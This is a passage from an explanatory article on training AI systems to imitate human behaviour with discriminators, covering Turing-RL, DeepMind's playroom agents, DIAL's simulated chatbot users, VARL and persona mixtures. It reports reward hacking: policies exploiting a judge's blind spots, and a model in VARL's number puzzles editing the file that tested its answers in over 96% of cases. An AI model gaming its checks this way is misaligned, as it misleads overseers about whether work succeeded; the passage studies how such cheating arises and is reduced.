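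People who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. Turing-RL's recruits were strangers who had read a few of the person's old messages. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which imitations of one person were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances. In the paper's own study, friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with him and with a language model imitating him. They told the two apart correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. The 95% interval is about 43% to 82%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and fairly reliable detection.

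### Learning the judge's blind spots

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts will learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to notice. The judge's instructions in Turing-RL list known signs of machine writing, such as numbered plans, stock phrases and too many dashes. A model can earn a higher reward by avoiding everything on the list, and it may lose no reward for signs that aren't on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Testing with a second language model and with people helps, but it can't reveal a weakness that all the judges share.

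Human judges and trained discriminators tend to miss different things. A discriminator might reward the slight tremor in the operators' steering, but nobody watching a video would see it, so a robot trained by human judges could steer without it and still pass as human. That may be fine for a game character, which only has to convince the player, but not for the simulator's artificial operators.

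One safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from a copy of the human data. If J(s,a) is the judge's reward and β sets the strength of a KL penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a|s) ∝ π_human(a|s) × e^(J(s,a)/β).

At the cycle lane, suppose the judge gives a reward of 0.6 for waiting and 0.5 for rolling out. With β = 0.1, the share of waiting rises from 30% to 54%. With β = 0.01, it rises to more than 99.9%. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the crowd, including its errors, while a weak one lets the judge's preference dominate. Turing-RL includes a small penalty of this kind, which keeps the model close to its supervised version.

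Engineers can also retrain the judge on the policy's latest behaviour, which brings back the adversarial training loop. This is practical for a classifier but expensive for a human crowd. A cheaper check is to show judges many crossings at once. A robot that always waits looks human in any single video, but judges would easily recognise it if they saw 20 of its crossings beside 20 by different operators, of whom about six would wait.

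## Discriminators trained on the language and actions of many people

Most of the adversarial experiments so far used demonstrations from a few trained programs, and even AILAD's strategy game had only 25 human players. A few projects have trained discriminators on data from far larger groups. With that many contributors, it matters who got into the dataset and whether the trained policy covers the range of their behavior.

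### DeepMind's playroom

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) recorded pairs of people in a simulated room full of toys and furniture. One person received a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", and turned it into a specific instruction or question. The other person carried it out or answered. The pairs produced 610,608 episodes, about two years of play.

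The agent learned from these recordings through behaviour cloning and GAIL at the same time. Behaviour cloning trained it to predict people's actions. The GAIL discriminator received short sequences of what the agent saw and read, but not its actions, so the discriminator's reward encouraged the agent to reach the situations that people reach.

A discriminator can recognise a recording from many irrelevant details in its images, such as the exact colour of a few pixels. The researchers therefore cropped, rotated and shifted the images at random. They also gave the discriminator a second task, deciding whether an instruction and a video came from the same episode, and gave the policy similar extra tasks.

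In a small test, the agent had to put a named object on a bed. With GAIL and the extra tasks but no behaviour cloning, it never improved on its random starting policy. With behaviour cloning alone, it seemed to pick objects at random. Combining behaviour cloning with GAIL worked reasonably well, and adding the extra tasks worked best.

The order was similar on the full dataset, where human raters watched videos of each agent following instructions and answering questions:

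| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20% |
| Behaviour cloning and extra tasks | 37% |
| The same, with GAIL | 47% |
| The same, with GAIL and replayed human instructions | 57% |
| Human players | over 90% |

During GAIL training, a second copy of the agent gave the instructions. In half of those episodes, the researchers replayed a real person's instructions instead, which helped because the second copy's early instructions made little sense.

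The agents trained with GAIL were better at the tasks than the others but worse at predicting people's actions in new recordings. The prediction test covers only states that people reached, so it doesn't measure compounding errors.

Abramson and colleagues also noticed that when the discriminator began to give low probabilities to human recordings it hadn't trained on, the agent usually went on to behave poorly. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it is consistent with the discriminator having memorised its training recordings. If the recordings came from a crowd, such a discriminator would probably give low probabilities to recordings of unusual people first, and the agent would then get more reward for avoiding their styles. An average over all the new recordings could hide this, so engineers would do better to check the probabilities for each person separately.

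The success rates don't measure variety, so an agent that carried out each instruction in one fixed way could score as well as one that varied as people do. When the agent gave instructions, it used common words about as often as people did, but its vocabulary contained only about 550 words, so it couldn't reproduce anyone's rarer ones. The researchers acknowledged that imitation copies people's clumsiness and lapses of attention, and they expected to need human feedback to remove these flaws.

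A year later, many of the same researchers dropped the discriminator. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes MIA, an agent that learned from nearly three years of play in a larger simulated house. Its training combined behaviour cloning with one extra task, matching images to language. People who gave MIA instructions rated it successful over 70% of the time, about three-quarters of the rate for human players. On the earlier dataset, it also beat the earlier agent trained without GAIL by an average of 20% on automatic tests. More data and a better network evidently improved the agent considerably, but the researchers didn't test whether adding a discriminator would have helped further.

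### DIAL: simulated users of a mental-health chatbot

Slingshot AI runs a mental-health support chatbot called Ash, and its developers want to find faults in a new version before real users do. They can test it first with simulated users, but these will expose the faults only if they are realistic. When the researchers merely prompted language models to play users, the models were too agreeable. GPT-4o, for example, almost never expressed anger at the chatbot.

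Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, began by training a language model on 160,000 real sessions. It learned to predict a user's next message from the conversation so far, the user's background and a summary of the session. This made the simulated users less agreeable but also repetitive. To correct that, DIAL, short for direct iterative adversarial learning, repeats five steps:

1. Let the simulator hold conversations with the chatbot.
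2. Train a new discriminator to tell these conversations from real ones. After each user message, it outputs the probability p_t that the user is real.
3. Score each message by how much it changes the log-odds: r_t = log[p_t/(1 − p_t)] − log[p_{t−1}/(1 − p_{t−1})].
4. Take the two messages with the lowest scores and generate eight alternatives to each. Pair the best alternative with a worse one, and keep the pair only if the first has a positive score and the second a negative one.
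5. Train the simulator on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred message more likely relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning.

If a message lowers p_t from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores −1.39. If the next message leaves p_t at 0.2, it scores zero, so the penalty falls on the message that revealed the simulator.

Although Zhu and colleagues don't present it this way, the score is closely related to AIRL's reward. With a perfect discriminator, equal numbers of real and simulated sessions, and the same chatbot in both, it equals

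r_t = log[π_human(message)/π(message)],

where both probabilities depend on the conversation so far. Suppose real users answer a certain question with "idk" 20% of the time and the simulator does so 60% of the time. "Idk" then scores log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, and the other answers score log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. In theory, DPO leads to a policy proportional to π × e^(r/β), where β limits how far one round of training can move it. The researchers set β to 1. The new share of "idk" would be 0.6 × 1/3 = 20%, so a single round would restore the real frequencies.

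DIAL only approximates this. It always prefers the higher-scoring message, whereas the theory behind DPO assumes that the lower-scoring one is sometimes preferred. The simulator can therefore overcorrect and produce "idk" too rarely, which the next round's discriminator has to correct.

| Measure | Before DIAL | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's correlation with the truth, tenth turn | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | – |
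| How often people identified the real session | 67% | 64% | 56% | 55% | – |
| Share of word pairs in a session that are distinct | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| Correlation with real failure rates | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 | – |
| KL divergence between kinds of failure | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.15 | – |

The correlations in the first row correspond to accuracies of about 90%, 80%, 76% and 67%. After the third round, the discriminator's correlation at the first message was only 0.06, little better than guessing. The remaining differences show up mainly over several messages.

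The evidence from human judges is weaker. Four members of the team made a total of 100 choices per simulator, so the fall from 67% to 55% could be due to chance.

The third row measures variety within one session, so a thousand simulated users who all talked the same way could still score well if none of them repeated themselves. GPT-4o scored 84%, as high as DIAL, although its messages were unlike real users' messages. MAUVE is a better measure of the population's spread. It sorts everyone's messages into clusters and compares how often real and simulated messages fall into each. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. GPT-4o scored 0.13, while the simulator scored 0.94 before DIAL and between 0.96 and 0.98 over the three rounds of DIAL. But MAUVE compares single messages, so it doesn't show whether each simulated user resembles one real person throughout.

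DIAL seems to have changed users' wording more than their behaviour. The share of messages in which users agreed, objected or lost interest was already close to the real share before DIAL and hardly changed afterwards.

The fourth row, which matters most to the developers, compares how often 14 versions of the chatbot failed with simulated users and with real ones. With only 14 versions, the 95% interval is about 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82 and about zero to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.53. DIAL probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

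The failure counts are also noisy because a language model, GPT-5, produced them. A person who checked 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the failures it reported. GPT-5 counted failures in both real and simulated sessions, so the correlation shows that both kinds of user provoke what GPT-5 counts as a failure.

In a separate check, the simulator from before DIAL predicted that a change to three chatbots would make all of them fail more often. With real users, the failure rate rose clearly for one chatbot and slightly for another, and fell slightly for the third.

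### VARL: a correctness check multiplied by D

Like Turing-RL, DIAL trains a model whose only job is to resemble people. Often the output also has to be correct. A program can test whether a bug fix works, but it can't easily test whether the fix is one that a programmer would want to read. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two aims in a method called VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward for an output y is

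C(y) × D(φ(y)),

where C is 1 if y passes the check and 0 if it fails, and φ selects the features that the discriminator receives. The discriminator compares human outputs with the model's correct ones, since incorrect outputs earn nothing whatever D is.

They tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Before VARL | VARL | Check alone | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing: fixes that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but large rewrites | Small edits, no gain in accuracy |
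| Stories: wins against a human story | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but less variety | Slightly more wins than before |
| Number puzzles: true accuracy | 20% | 60% | Almost always cheats | Little cheating, little gain in accuracy |

In bug fixing, the model trained on the check alone rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about the same size as people's. The discriminator couldn't replace the check, probably because the size of an edit is easy to see in the demonstrations, while the reason a fix works is not.

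For stories, the check was a language model that compared each story with a human-written one and picked the better one. A different language model judged the final results. When the researchers trained on the check alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. With VARL, the mix of tones stayed much closer to that of the human-written stories.

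In the number puzzles, the model had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but it could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. Training on the test result alone led to cheating in over 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty for moving away from the demonstrations. With VARL, cheating rose briefly and then fell to about 1%. The researchers attribute the fall to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating as the model's behaviour once it became common, which lowered the reward for cheating.

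Multiplying the two parts of the reward was important here because when the researchers added them instead, a cheat could still earn the reward for passing. In bug fixing, though, adding worked about as well.

### What VARL leaves out of the match

The feature map φ determines which aspects of human variation VARL matches. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. The researchers therefore had another language model summarise each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and gave the discriminator only the summary. If the summary never mentions dialect, for example, the model loses no reward for dropping every dialect.

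In the number puzzles, VARL also almost lost a behaviour that the discriminator did receive. The demonstrations came from a language model, which cheated in 10% of them. A policy that reproduced the range of behaviour in the demonstrations would cheat about as often, but VARL's policy cheated only about 1% of the time. This may be because a behaviour has to occur before it can earn a reward, so once the model has almost stopped doing something, it has little chance to learn that D would be high for it.

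It was good that the cheats disappeared, but a legitimate style that one author in ten uses could disappear in the same way. This might not show up in the story results, which are the average distance between human and model stories over 15 features, such as genre and tone. Losing a category with a 10% share would add less than 0.01 to that average.

VARL can also preserve a crowd's mistake, because its reward gives little protection against a bad habit that usually has no consequences. At the cycle lane, suppose the check fails any crossing in which a cyclist brakes. As before, rolling out passes 90% of the time and waiting 99% of the time, and 70% of operators roll out. With a perfect discriminator that is given the robot's action, training settles where both actions earn the same average reward. The robot then rolls out 68% of the time, only slightly less often than the operators. Training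 on the check alone would teach the robot to wait every time, as would VARL if the check failed every crossing in which the robot rolled out.

### Who counts as human

Before training a discriminator, somebody has to decide which people, and which of their outputs, count as human.

| Data | Contributors | What shaped the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom | Contractors on an hourly wage | The researchers chose the prompts |
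| DIAL | English-speaking users of one chatbot | Users had to agree to research |
| VARL, bug fixes | Entrants in programming competitions | Short contest programs only |
| VARL, stories | Writers on Reddit | The researchers kept stories with high comment scores |
| VARL, number puzzles | One language model | 10% of the demonstrations cheated |

The stories are the clearest case, because readers' votes filtered them before training. Suppose 80% of writers use a familiar style and 20% an unusual one. If 10% of the familiar stories and 5% of the unusual ones score high enough to be kept, the unusual style's share falls from 20% to 11%. The discriminator treats 11% as the human rate, so it would penalise a model that reproduced the original 20%. Votes also depend on how many people saw a story, so some good ones are probably missing.

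This filter acts like the quality scores in 2IWIL, except that it gives each story a weight of 0 or 1. It suits a writing assistant, which should imitate stories that people enjoyed, but it would be wrong for a simulation of Reddit's writers because it removes most of the weak stories along with the unpopular styles.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains that without prompts, people in the playroom might have settled into a few kinds of activity. The prompts gave the agent a wider range of skills to learn, but the frequency of each task reflects the researchers' choices rather than what the players would have done on their own.

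DIAL's sample leaves out people who declined to take part in research, and they may differ from those who agreed. Zhu and colleagues warn that a simulator can repeat biases in its data and put some groups at a disadvantage. They report how well the simulator matches users as a whole, so it could still match a small group badly.

None of these studies measured how much annotator noise the training can tolerate, and Damani and colleagues leave unreliable checks to future work.

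### Persona mixtures

A language model can also learn from a large population without a discriminator. In its first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict text by huge numbers of authors, most of it from the web. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the result as a mixture of speakers. For a finite number of speakers, their formula for the next message u in a conversation c is

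p(u|c) = Σ_z p(z|c) p(u|c, z),

where z stands for a speaker with particular beliefs, feelings and goals.

This resembles the mixture policy, but the weights p(z|c) depend on the whole conversation. As the conversation goes on, fewer speakers fit what has been said, so the model can keep to one person's style. The memoryless robot that passed the fountain on the left and the statue on the right could not do this. Kang and colleagues start the model with a sample of a particular person's dialogue. A short list of traits, such as age and job, would fit far too many people.

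Training a pretrained model to be an assistant gives it one consistent voice, which makes it worse at imitating a population. One study compared seven pretrained models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. It reported MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text matches human text, for three of the collections. On those three, the larger pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the assistant versions scored much lower.

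The assistants also behaved differently from people. In a travel-planning task, each user had a private list of preferences. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the human user and the pretrained model said they were well, while the assistant version immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the pandemic. On average, the assistants expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, by a language model's count, compared with 0.9 for people.

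Pretrained models sometimes go off topic, so the researchers also tried a tandem, in which the pretrained model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one without changing it. The tandem came closest to people in how it ordered requests, answers and other moves over three turns. Its messages were almost as varied as the pretrained model's, although always picking the most suitable candidate could have reduced variety.

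Kang and colleagues expect that closing the remaining gap will require a discriminator that trains alongside the simulator, since a fixed judge can't detect a lack of variety. So far they have only proposed giving this discriminator the internal activations of the chatbot that the simulated users will help to train. If the discriminator couldn't tell simulated users from real ones using those activations, the chatbot would be less able to treat the two differently.

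DIAL and VARL's story writer both started from assistant models, so assistant training may have already removed some of the variety that their discriminators restored. An obvious next test would be to start from a pretrained model instead.

Pretraining data is also unrepresentative, since people who write little online contribute little to it. Kang and colleagues do not identify which groups the mixture under-represents. They report that the models contain too much knowledge to imitate less knowledgeable people well. Pretrained models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.
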